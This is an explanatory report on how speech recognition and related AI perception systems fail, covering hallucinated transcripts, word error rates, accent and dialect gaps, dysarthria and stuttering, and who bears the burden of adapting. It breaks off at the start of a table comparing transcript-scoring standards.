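# Who bears the burden of adapting when AI perception fails

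## How machines perceive people and how they fail

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. It takes dictation, captions video, answers telephones and drafts medical notes. Related software matches faces to identity photographs and describes pictures to blind people. All of these systems have perception failures, which means they sometimes get wrong what someone said, who is there or what a picture shows. Some people meet these failures much more often than others do, and not every failure has someone to make up for it.

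Some family doctors' practices (GP surgeries) in South Yorkshire, England, now use a speech system, often called Emma, instead of a receptionist to answer the phone. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog, Healthwatch Doncaster, describes one woman's call. She rang because she needed to be seen that day and the app had offered her an appointment a week away. The system could not make out what she was saying and kept repeating itself. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears. When she explained her symptoms, she was told to go to the hospital emergency department (A&E), and she hung up, but the figures the surgery receives count the call as answered.

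Several people or organisations could have made up for that error. The caller could repeat herself, spell the words out or travel to the surgery. A relative could ring on her behalf, or a receptionist could help her at the front desk. The surgery, which chose the system, could pay someone to check its output for errors and get them fixed, though Healthwatch Doncaster thinks that is realistically a full-time job. The developer could train the system on more Yorkshire voices. If the caller does go to A&E, taxpayers fund the visit.

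Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, disputes this criticism, saying that it trains Emma on a wide range of accents and that more than 90% of patients report an improvement, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Healthwatch Doncaster also heard from many patients who prefer the system to the old queue. The criticism and the praise can both be accurate, because a system can work well for 90% of callers and still fail the other 10% every time they call.

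### From sound to text

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. The software cuts these measurements into very short slices and works out how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. A bad line, a noisy room or a distant speaker degrades the signal at this stage, and later steps can only estimate what was lost.

Many apps also run a voice activity detector at this point, a small model that decides whether a stretch of audio contains speech, and discard whatever it classifies as non-speech. This can make transcription much less accurate for quiet voices. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, recorded one person reading English messages aloud, some of them under the breath, and fed the recordings to Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser. On the quiet, breathy readings, Whisper made about 10 errors per hundred words. When a detector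 first removed supposed silence, Whisper made about 51, because much of the speech never reached it.

The software must next decide from a pause whether the speaker has finished, a step called endpointing. If it waits too long, the conversation drags, and if it doesn't wait long enough, it cuts people off. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points out that the usual assumptions about pauses fit typical adult conversation but not everyone's. Someone who stops mid-sentence to find a word loses their turn, even if the system would have recognised every word correctly.

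The audio then goes through the acoustic encoder, a stack of neural-network layers that turns the slices into lists of numbers, each summarising the speech at one moment. This is where one speech sound is mistaken for another, particularly when the speaker's vowels or rhythm were rare in the network's training recordings. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed one layer at a time in two recognisers whose encoders have 17 and 18 layers. Bypassing any single layer in the middle of the stack barely changed the transcripts, but when the last layer was bypassed, most transcripts in both systems lost nearly all resemblance to the speech. The information the next step needs to spell words becomes readable only at the very end of the encoder.

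That next step is the decoder, which turns the encoder's numbers into words. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, distinguish three generations of design. The oldest maps audio straight to letters and has no model of which words usually follow which, so its mistakes tend to be easy to spot. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) gives an example from such a recogniser after training on just ten minutes of transcribed speech, in which "I'm mister Christopher from London" came out as "im mister crestifer frome lunden".

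Later decoders predict likely words. Whisper's decoder picked up the habits of written language from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest generation goes further and uses a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, as the decoder; *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the arrangement as a speech encoder, a connector network and a language model. In both cases the decoder chooses each word using the audio and the words it has already written. If X is the encoder's output and w₁ to wₙ are the words, the probability of a whole transcript is

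P(w₁ … wₙ | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, X)

This usually helps a lot. If a click on the line hides the first sound of "bill", the words "I need to pay the" make "bill" much more likely than "pill". But if X carries almost no information, because the person paused or the encoder could not recognize the accent, each term depends almost entirely on the earlier words, and the highest-scoring transcript is whatever people commonly write. The result is fluent text that nobody spoke, which researchers call a hallucination.

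Silence is the cleanest test of whether a speech recognizer invents words, because the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran a large version of Whisper on 42 clips of empty room tone. It produced words for 61.9% of them and at least a punctuation mark for every one. Whisper also invents words when someone is speaking. In one recording from Ginjala and colleagues, the speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and Whisper transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The trouble is that the replacement is the more probable English sentence.

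It would be too quick to conclude that a stronger language model always means more invention. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out chunks of audio, Whisper inserted tens of thousands of extra words, mostly by getting stuck in repeating loops, while the decoders built on large language models inserted 38 times fewer. They put more weight on how heavily a system compresses the audio before the decoder receives it. Sayed and colleagues add another qualification. Of the 354 transcripts they had a language model classify in their layer-bypassing and related experiments, none was a fluent fabrication; the damaged systems mostly produced garble or repetition. Losing touch with the audio seems to be necessary for a fluent invention but not enough to cause one. (One of their two recognisers has no language model in its decoder, so the finding may not carry over to Whisper.)

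Last, the software tidies the text by adding capitals and punctuation and turning "seven" into "7". It may also remove "um". This step can produce the wrong number format or, in some languages, the wrong alphabet. People outside a commercial service sometimes cannot tell which step lost a word, as Mansoor and colleagues concede about their own results.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, using the fewest possible changes, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Then

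WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If someone tells a phone "call my sister about the bill" and the transcript reads "call my system about bill", the transcript has one substitution ("system" for "sister") and one deletion (the missing "the"). Two errors in six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. WER can exceed 100% because extra words, called insertions, count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken. Sayed and colleagues found a one-word "no" transcribed as "you know", which is one substitution and one insertion for one spoken word, or a WER of 200%.

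Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, though some words matter more to listeners than others. Losing "the" from the request about the bill does the caller no harm, but turning "sister" into "system" ruins the request. An average can also hide how errors are distributed. Mansoor and colleagues note that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences of similar length could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing. In their test, two commercial services, Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, scored 7.4% and 7.3% on speech in a quiet room. On whispered speech they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, and missing words accounted for nearly all of the difference. The test used one reader and only 16 whispered messages, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a buyer who looked only at the quiet-room scores would have thought the two services equivalent.

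### Flagged, silent and cut short

It matters a good deal to callers whether the system shows any sign that it is having trouble. Many systems attach a confidence score to their output, the system's estimate of how likely that output is to be right. *Can Voice Interfaces Understand Accents, Speech Impediments, and Cultural Nuances?*, a page by the consultancy AnswerLab, illustrates the score's use with an order for a piece of pie. The system adds the pie when confidence is high, asks whether "a piece of pie" is right when confidence is middling, and apologises and asks the customer to repeat the order when confidence is low.

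That last reply is a flagged failure, meaning the system signals that something has gone wrong. Flagged failures are irritating, but at least somebody knows about them. The caller in Care Opinion's *only if you are a native British speaker or want* (2015) rang London's Royal National Throat, Nose & Ear Hospital and asked for the "Nose, Ear and Throat hospital". The automated line kept playing an apology for not recognising the name. After several tries the caller hung up, joking about elocution lessons. When the caller complained, the hospital promised to add other versions of its name, so for once the organisation agreed to adapt instead of leaving it to the caller.

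A silent failure is a wrong output that looks normal, so nobody gets a warning. Decoders that predict likely words are prone to silent failures because they tend to turn unusual speech into ordinary text. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) describes a Dutch recording that broke off before a child had finished the word "blazen"; the recogniser wrote the whole word anyway. The study found few such cases, but a teacher using the transcript to check reading would have seen a perfect answer. The stakes are higher in a clinic, where a wrong drug name can look as normal as the right one. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, the national patients' watchdog, found that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, had made errors of this kind.

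The same speech recogniser can signal a failure in one product but not in another, depending on the software that runs it. Whisper's original software can apply thresholds to the model's own probabilities to reject doubtful output. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, does not offer those thresholds. A company that switches to vLLM may lose the warning without changing the recogniser.

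Some systems also fail by not letting the person finish. In *I blocked. Account number not recognised, call ended*, Hamish Richardson, who stammers, describes a 2022 call to close a household account. About an hour in, an automated system asked him to read out an account number of more than ten characters. He blocked on the last one, and the system said the number was not recognised and ended the call. The message sounded like an ordinary error report, but he needed more time to finish, and being asked to repeat the number would not have helped much if he had blocked again under the same time limit.

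Face checks and image descriptions can fail in the same ways. A face check scores how closely a camera image resembles a stored photograph and accepts anything above a threshold. It can reject the right person and show an error message, accept the wrong person with no warning, or time out before someone with a tremor has got their face into the frame. An app that describes pictures can report that it cannot identify an object, confidently name the wrong medicine, or take the photograph before a blind user has finished aiming the camera.

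### Accent, dialect and atypical speech

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Everyone has one, including newsreaders and the people who build speech systems. An accent seems neutral only to people who grew up around it. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, has consistent rules. In AAE, "she be working" means that she usually works, so a transcript that changes it to "she is working" changes the meaning.

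Atypical speech differs from what most listeners expect, because of a disability, an illness or a person's way of speaking. It includes stammering and dysarthria, which is slow, slurred or imprecise speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a person with learning difficulties and speech issues who only wanted to order a prescription but expected that the system "won't understand me like a real human".

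The difficulty lies in the mismatch between the caller's speech and the speech that trained the system, not in the caller's speech itself. A practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that the local accent "is not easy to pick up on", though it is the accent most callers in Barnsley or Doncaster would expect to hear. Lin and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to an old habit of treating prestigious varieties of speech as correct and others as improper, which training recordings carry into software. The resulting gaps in error rate are measurable and, for some groups, large.

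### The burden of adapting

The burden of adapting is the effort, time and money that people spend making up for a perception failure, and the distress they feel in doing so. It can fall on anyone, such as a caller who repeats her postcode, a receptionist who rings back or a developer who pays for new recordings.

The burden of adapting to an error is different from the harm the error does if nobody corrects it. If an AI scribe records the wrong drug and no one notices, nobody has to adapt, but the patient may take the wrong medicine. A low burden can therefore mean either that a system works well or that its errors go uncorrected. The same person can also bear both the burden and the harm. The woman who hung up in tears had spent time trying to be understood and still had no appointment.

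Sometimes the burden of adapting protects people from harm. When Emma cannot make out a word, it asks callers to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). Healthwatch Doncaster accepts the reason, which is that mishearing a medicine's name could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. But most people cannot spell their medication, and hardly anyone knows the phonetic alphabet. Callers with the strongest local accents or with names uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked.

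## Error gaps between accents and dialects

An error gap is the difference in a system's error rate between two groups of users. If a phone system gets 5 of every 100 words wrong for callers from one town and 15 for callers from another, the gap is 10 percentage points. To measure the gap fairly, the two groups need to say similar things into similar microphones. Otherwise, the gap may come from a bad connection or difficult names instead of from how people talk.

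### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known measurement compares Black and white Americans. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on nearly 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The two sets of recordings were matched on the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and each system had a substantial gap.

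The 16-point gap could have come from differences in word choice or pronunciation. To find out which, the researchers compared identical phrases that Black and white speakers had happened to say, and found that the gap was just as large. They therefore traced the problem to the acoustic part of the recognisers, which links sounds to words, and recommended training on more African American speech.

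### Sixteen systems over four years

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2020, mostly because developers have trained larger models on more recordings. If more recordings bring in more kinds of speech, the error gap between accents should close without anyone working on it. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* on 16 prominent systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's Deepspeech to Meta's Omnilingual. They ran each system on 8 sets of English recordings that the developers had not used in their own published tests. One set covers accents of Britain and Ireland, and the others centre on people who speak English as a second language.

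The comparison in each set of recordings is between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average word error rate (WER). The standard was mainstream US English, or standard southern British English for the British and Irish recordings. Averaged over the whole period, the gap ranged from 9 points between Irish and southern British speakers to 26 points between Vietnamese speakers of English and Americans reading from *The Little Prince*.

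They then used a rank correlation to test whether newer systems had smaller gaps. The correlation would be −1 if every release had a smaller gap than the one before it, and around 0 if release date made no difference. The decline was statistically significant in only two of the eight sets, the British and Irish recordings (−0.75) and L2-Arctic, a set of second-language speakers (−0.60). But on L2-Arctic, the system that performed best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. On the British and Irish recordings, the gap shrank for years but grew again over the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was 9.2 points, the average for the whole period.

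Word error rate (WER) rose sharply for some accents from one system to the next. The largest increase was for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a language spoken in Uganda. On one set of short sentences, their WER was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper that preceded it. Metzger and colleagues averaged all the increases between systems on those sentences and found a mean of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for Americans.

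The 65-point drop is less alarming than it looks, because Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not as an upgrade to Whisper. Whisper users could keep using Whisper. The gaps are also larger than a typical second-language speaker would experience, because the comparison always uses the accent with the most errors. With only 16 systems, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 is not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a slow improvement in the other six sets. The results do show that a system's release date is not a reliable guide to the size of its gap. Someone who picked the newest of these systems for callers in Ireland would have got a gap no smaller than the four-year average.

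### Black speakers and the newest decoders

None of those eight sets compares Black and white Americans. Ginjala and colleagues, whose tests of invented text came up earlier, made that comparison on clean audio, using about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech. In this Meta collection, people in the US all read the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. The nine models they tested span all three generations of decoder.

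| Model | Decoder | WER, white speakers | WER, Black speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | No language model | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 |
| Whisper-medium | Learned from transcripts | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Large language model | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 |
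| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Large language model | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Large language model | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | Large language model | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Large language model | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 |

Fair-Speech sorts speakers into seven ethnic groups, and all nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. For every model except Whisper-large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers is too large to attribute to chance.

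Large language models learn mostly from standard written English and might "correct" a dialect into it, so there was good reason to fear that they would widen the racial gap in speech recognition. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that they do not, but this depends on how the gap is measured. They divide the word error rate (WER) of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group, and Granite-Speech-8B has a lower ratio (2.28) than all three Whisper models (3.13 to 4.04). But the group Whisper served best was Asian speakers, not white speakers. The difference in WER between Black and white speakers is smaller for Whisper-large-v3 than for any of the five newer systems.

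The table more firmly supports a different point, that Black speakers are getting better transcripts. On identical recordings, their WER fell from 41.6% with wav2vec 2.0 to 8.5% with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Someone dictating a message goes from retyping most sentences to fixing the odd word, which matters a lot even if a gap remains. White speakers gained more from the latest step, from Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, with WER falling by 6.6 points for them and 1.7 for Black speakers.

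On short sentences that volunteers read aloud for the Common Voice collection, Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% for Indian accents and 3.6% for Canadian ones. About half of the errors on Indian accents were insertions. Many of the inserted words were small grammatical words, but 43% of the insertions came from loops, in which the model repeats a phrase. When one reader said "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", Whisper wrote "the 1st day of the" over and over. A smaller Whisper model had an error rate of 13.2% on the same Indian-accented recordings, so in this case scaling up widened the gap. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates of 7.8% for Indian accents and 4.6% for Canadian ones.

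### Phone calls and one-word answers

In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had 156 speakers with 14 different accents improvise conversations between customers and agents, which are closer to real calls than prepared sentences read aloud. The speech company AppTek commissioned the 128.6 hours of recordings specifically for testing. None of them had been public before, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

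Across 12 open models, which anybody can download, the average WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American speakers, 10.1% for speakers of African American English (AAE), 14.1% for Scottish speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. A Scottish customer could therefore expect about twice as many wrong words as a general American one. The AAE figure may be too low, since nine of the ten speakers were women, and all nine of Ginjala's models made fewer errors on women than on men on Fair-Speech.

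On these calls, Whisper-large-v3 had a lower WER for the Indian speakers (11.9%) than for the Canadians (14.5%), the reverse of the order on Common Voice. The older Whisper-large-v2 had a WER of 33.0% on the same Indian speakers. With only 10 to 16 people per accent, the average can shift a lot because of a few unusual speakers or a few transcripts in which the model repeats text in a loop. A buyer concerned with how a system will handle Indian callers would do better to test it on recordings of such calls than to rely on either published number.

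Beck and colleagues found that a model with a lower average word error rate is not necessarily more even across accents when the gap between accents is measured relative to that model's average. Their results look more hopeful when the gap is measured in percentage points. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest average error rate of the 12 models and also the smallest gap, 6.4 points between its best accent (Australian) and its worst (Scottish).

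Short answers are harder to transcribe than conversation. Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from 138 speakers from 54 countries for *CARB* and tested eight models on the recordings. Many of the speakers read the same short answers to questions, and three English tutors rated how strong each speaker's accent was. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers with heavy accents as for native speakers.

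The tutors also listened to 402 recordings from two of the speakers and judged whether the pronunciation was acceptable. This matters because a recogniser could reasonably fail on a word that human listeners would not understand either. Whisper still made an error in about 40% of the accented answers the tutors accepted, and the other models did worse, with errors in up to 80%. However, the sample included only two speakers, and the tutors disagreed on about a third of the recordings. Accent also cannot explain all of Whisper's 40%, because single words are hard to recognise whoever says them. The eight models got between 34% and 68% of single words wrong, compared with 7% to 24% of the words in full sentences.

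If someone says only "cake", and the vowel sounds a little like the one in "kick", the decoder has no neighbouring words to help it identify the word. Automated phone lines often ask for one-word answers like this. Playing the recogniser the question along with the answer helped, most of all with single words and stronger accents, but it also made the models more likely to replace a wrong answer with the expected one. This would be useful on a booking line but a serious problem in a reading test, where it would hide the reader's mistakes. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that reading tests are one of the technology's uses in schools.

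### Commercial models and the speaker's face

Nearly all these results come from open models, and there is less evidence on the paid services through which many people use speech recognition. Metzger and colleagues included Google's Chirp-3, from October 2025, which did 5.7 points better on Irish speakers than the newer Omnilingual. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *You Have a Face for Radio*, tested another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 50 recordings for each of three accents. From audio alone, it had a WER of 6.7% for US accents, 7.2% for Indian ones and 8.8% for UK ones. These small differences are encouraging, but the margins of error are three or four points either way, and the researchers deliberately chose well-rated recordings.

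Some speech recognisers use video of the mouth to help with noisy sound. Nachesa and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a model also receives video of the speaker. They used lip-sync software to make the faces in 500 photographs each appear to speak 150 recordings, which produced 75,000 videos. Since each recording stayed the same, any change in its transcript had to come from the picture.

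The transcripts changed with the face shown. With mWhisper-Flamingo, a model built to combine sound and lip movements, Indian-accented recordings had a WER about 4 points higher when the face belonged to an Indian man than when it belonged to an Asian American man. Gemini's largest difference on clear sound was 1.2 points, between Indian and white men's faces. These are the largest differences among many pairs of groups, though they remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and real video might give different results. Human listeners can show a similar bias when they see a photograph of the speaker. For software, switching off the video is an easy remedy when the sound is clear, because both models then made fewer errors on average.

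### Where the gaps come from

The mismatch between callers' speech and training speech starts with the big public speech collections, which lean heavily towards mainstream US English. Multilingual collections do not necessarily correct this. Metzger and colleagues point out that VoxPopuli, a collection of European speech, has 15 accents of English, but they make up only 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours. The English in Fleurs, another multilingual collection, sounds like mainstream US English throughout.

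A dataset that includes a dialect can still misrepresent it if the transcribers do not know the dialect. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and list this among the ways speech recognition fails to represent African American English, alongside training data and tests that treat standard English as the norm. If a transcriber changes "she be working" to "she is working", a model trained on the transcript learns the mistake, and a test that uses the transcript as the right answer penalises a model for transcribing the words correctly.

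The gaps persist partly because most of developers' own tests ignore accent. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for the 16 systems they studied, and only 12 considered accent at all. Omnilingual's developers ran five, none of which did. A team that always tests on mainstream US English will notice if a new version gets worse at it and can fix the problem before release, but may never find out if the same version gets worse at Nkore-accented English.

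Many people in the American South pronounce vowels differently from speakers of other American accents, a pattern linguists call the Southern Vowel Shift. "Bed" can sound more like "bay-ud", for example, and a speech recogniser trained on other accents may match it to a different word. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested this with people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania, who read "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard passage aloud. The recogniser made more vowel errors on the Tennessee speakers, and the shift accounted for 50.2% of the errors for that group.

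That recogniser was DARLA, an academic tool with poor overall accuracy. An earlier test, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), measured its WER at 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to today's products, but the vowel analysis does explain a kind of error that commercial systems also make. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on speech from the Pacific Northwest, where many people pronounce "caught" and "cot" alike. When African American and Chicano speakers kept the two vowels apart, the systems sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught" and "tot" for "taught". Amazon's system had the lowest error rate, and IBM's was the most sensitive to vowel differences. These differences point to how each company trained its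 system, because accents that were simply harder to recognise should cause similar problems for all four.

AAE also differs from mainstream US English in consonants and grammar. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". Context can help correct many of the resulting transcription errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 on words where such changes occur and found that adding a language model cut the number of wrong transcriptions from 12,734 to 8,283.

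When a dialect's grammar differs from standard English, the language model may cause the error. In African American English, "she working" means that she is working now. Mojarad and Tang (2026) found in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that leaving out "is" or "are" in this way raised the word error rate of the whole utterance more than dropping consonants did. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not shrink. The habitual "be" in "she be working" may also be misrecognized. A decoder that favors standard English may output "she'll be working", which has only one wrong word but changes a present habit into a future action.

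### When a model marks a voice down

Axios reports that some companies now use AI to transcribe job interviews and score the candidates. Suppose two applicants read out the same answer, and a model that processes the audio directly gives one of them a lower score because of her accent. This is not obviously a perception failure, because the model may have recognized every word correctly.

Studies of how such models respond to accents have had mixed results. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent, and most of the larger differences appeared again in a second set of recordings from 24 speakers. The differences were largest when the model gave advice and smallest when it reviewed candidates, the task closest to hiring. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), replies to speakers with Eastern European accents did worse than replies to speakers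 with every other accent in head-to-head comparisons. But when the judge, a language model, picked the best and worst from a group of replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found models fairly robust to who was speaking, and more sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the answer choices.

One way to investigate the applicant's low mark is to have the model transcribe her answer. If the transcript is full of errors, the mark may result from a perception failure, which better recognition could fix. If the transcript is perfect, the fault more likely lies in how the model evaluates speakers. In that case, reducing its WER to zero would not help her, and an error gap measured in wrong words would miss the unfairness. The check is imperfect because a model may process the sound differently when its task is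 to give a mark.

The distinction also affects what the applicant can do. A caller can repeat or spell words that the system transcribed wrongly, but an applicant who lost marks for her accent despite a correct transcript has no words to correct. She could try changing her accent, but she would first have to learn that it had lowered her score.

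## Error gaps for people with disabilities

A speech recogniser can learn an accent from enough recordings because accents change sounds in fairly regular ways. Speech disabilities are harder to learn because they vary so much from person to person, and they disrupt recognition at different steps. Slurred consonants give the acoustic encoder less information, a repeated sound can cause decoder errors, and a long pause may end the recording early or cause the recogniser to output words nobody said. Blind and deaf people also often can't see or hear what the software got wrong.

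### Dysarthria

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested eight commercial services on 732 phrases from eight people with dysarthria, five with cerebral palsy and three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease. Four of the services are conventional recognisers. The other four are multimodal models, which are large language models that accept sound as well as text. Some hoped these models could use context to work out slurred words. The word error rates (WER) below are from September 2025.

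| Service | Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | Conventional | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Conventional | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | Conventional | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | Conventional | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Multimodal | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
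| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multimodal | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

Most of the services transcribed mildly dysarthric speech about as well as typical speech. On severely dysarthric speech, every service had a word error rate above 51%, and all four multimodal models did worse than the two best conventional recognisers.

Errors were spread unevenly across the phrases of speakers with severe dysarthria. Across the eight services, 9.9% of their phrases were transcribed perfectly, while 27.8% had the maximum word error rate (WER) of 100%. (Alsayegh and Masood capped each phrase at 100%. Without the cap, a single phrase would have dominated Gemini 2.5 Flash's average, because the model wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word phrase.) Results also differed greatly between speakers in the severe group. One had an average WER of 49.3% and another 77.5%,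 so the label is a poor guide to whether a service will work for a particular person.

Context did not help recover the slurred words, and sometimes it led to a more fluent error. GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost" and "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. Bad transcripts rarely preserved the gist. Of 1,857 transcripts with a word error rate of at least 50%, only 23 scored 70 or more out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

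Alsayegh and Masood then gave the multimodal models written prompts. The longest warned that the speech might be slurred and told the model not to guess, while the shortest only asked for a word-for-word English transcript. On severe dysarthria, GPT-4o's WER fell from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55% with every prompt. The gain seems to have come mostly from getting the models to answer in English. Without a prompt, GPT-4o had answered in another language on 38 of 284 phrases and GPT-4o Mini on 54. With any of the prompts, each model did so on at most 11.

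The Gemini models rarely switched from English to another language, and the prompts did not improve their transcripts of severely dysarthric speech. For moderate dysarthria, the longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's word error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%. A developer who added the same prompt for every user and model would therefore make some transcripts worse.

These numbers are a rough baseline because the severe group had only four speakers and newer models have since become available. They also leave out one- and two-word phrases such as "stop", which people often use to control lights and other devices. Systems for such commands often accept only a short list of phrases, so their error rates could be quite different.

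### Stuttering

About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound ("b-b-bill"), stretch one out, or block, which means they can't get the word out for a moment. In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. Sridhar transcribed every clip by hand and corrected the existing stuttering labels on more than a quarter of them. Fluent listeners find it hard to tell a block from a pause for thought, though a strained voice can indicate a block.

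Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 23.0% on fluent clips and about 41% on stuttered ones. The fluent figure is high partly because the clips last only three seconds, which gives the decoder little context. Repeated sounds had the highest WER, more than double that of fluent speech. Repeated whole words had a lower WER, probably because each repetition is still a word the decoder can recognize.

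*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for 13 people speaking spontaneously. The recogniser correctly transcribed 30% to 56% of repeated or broken-off words, compared with 73% to 78% of repeated or broken-off phrases. But speakers who broke up more words did not consistently get worse transcripts overall, so the number of disfluencies in someone's speech does not reliably predict how well software will transcribe it.

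Whisper also invents text more often when people stutter. The older large-v2 did so in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. In large-v3, the rates fell sharply to 2.9% and 0.9%, but a stuttered clip is still about three times as likely to contain invented text. Large-v2 often added a "thank you" or a block of unrelated text, while large-v3 usually adds a word or two to finish the sentence. Both versions sometimes transcribed a repeated sound as noises. When one speaker repeated a sound in "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times.

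*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. About 42% of the people who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools at all, and a common complaint was that assistants stop listening during a block or a long pause. Sridhar and Wu's tests couldn't reveal this problem, called an endpointing failure. They gave Whisper clips of a fixed length, so it never had to detect when the speaker had finished.

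The survey was small, and therapists recruited the respondents through their own networks. Most respondents rated their stutter as mild to moderate, but they said it got much worse in formal or stressful conversations. Error rates measured on podcast conversations may therefore understate the errors the same people would face when calling a bank.

Toyin and colleagues also reviewed 228 papers on stuttering and speech technology. Of these, 170 dealt with identifying or classifying stuttering, and fewer than a fifth reported working with people who stutter or with therapists. Researchers increasingly generate artificial stuttered speech, even though the survey respondents were very willing to donate real recordings.

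### Repeated sounds or intended words

People disagree about what a correct transcript of stuttered speech looks like. A verbatim transcript keeps the repetitions and every "um", while an intended transcript keeps only the words the speaker meant to say. If someone says "can can you um call back" and the software writes "can you call back", the output has no errors when scored against the four intended words. It has two deletions when scored against the six spoken words, for a word error rate (WER) of 33%. If the software had written all six words, its WER would be 0% against the verbatim transcript and 50% against the intended one.

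Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers both ways on 3,430 segments from interviews with people who stutter. The ranking changed with the standard:

| Recogniser | WER, intended words | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
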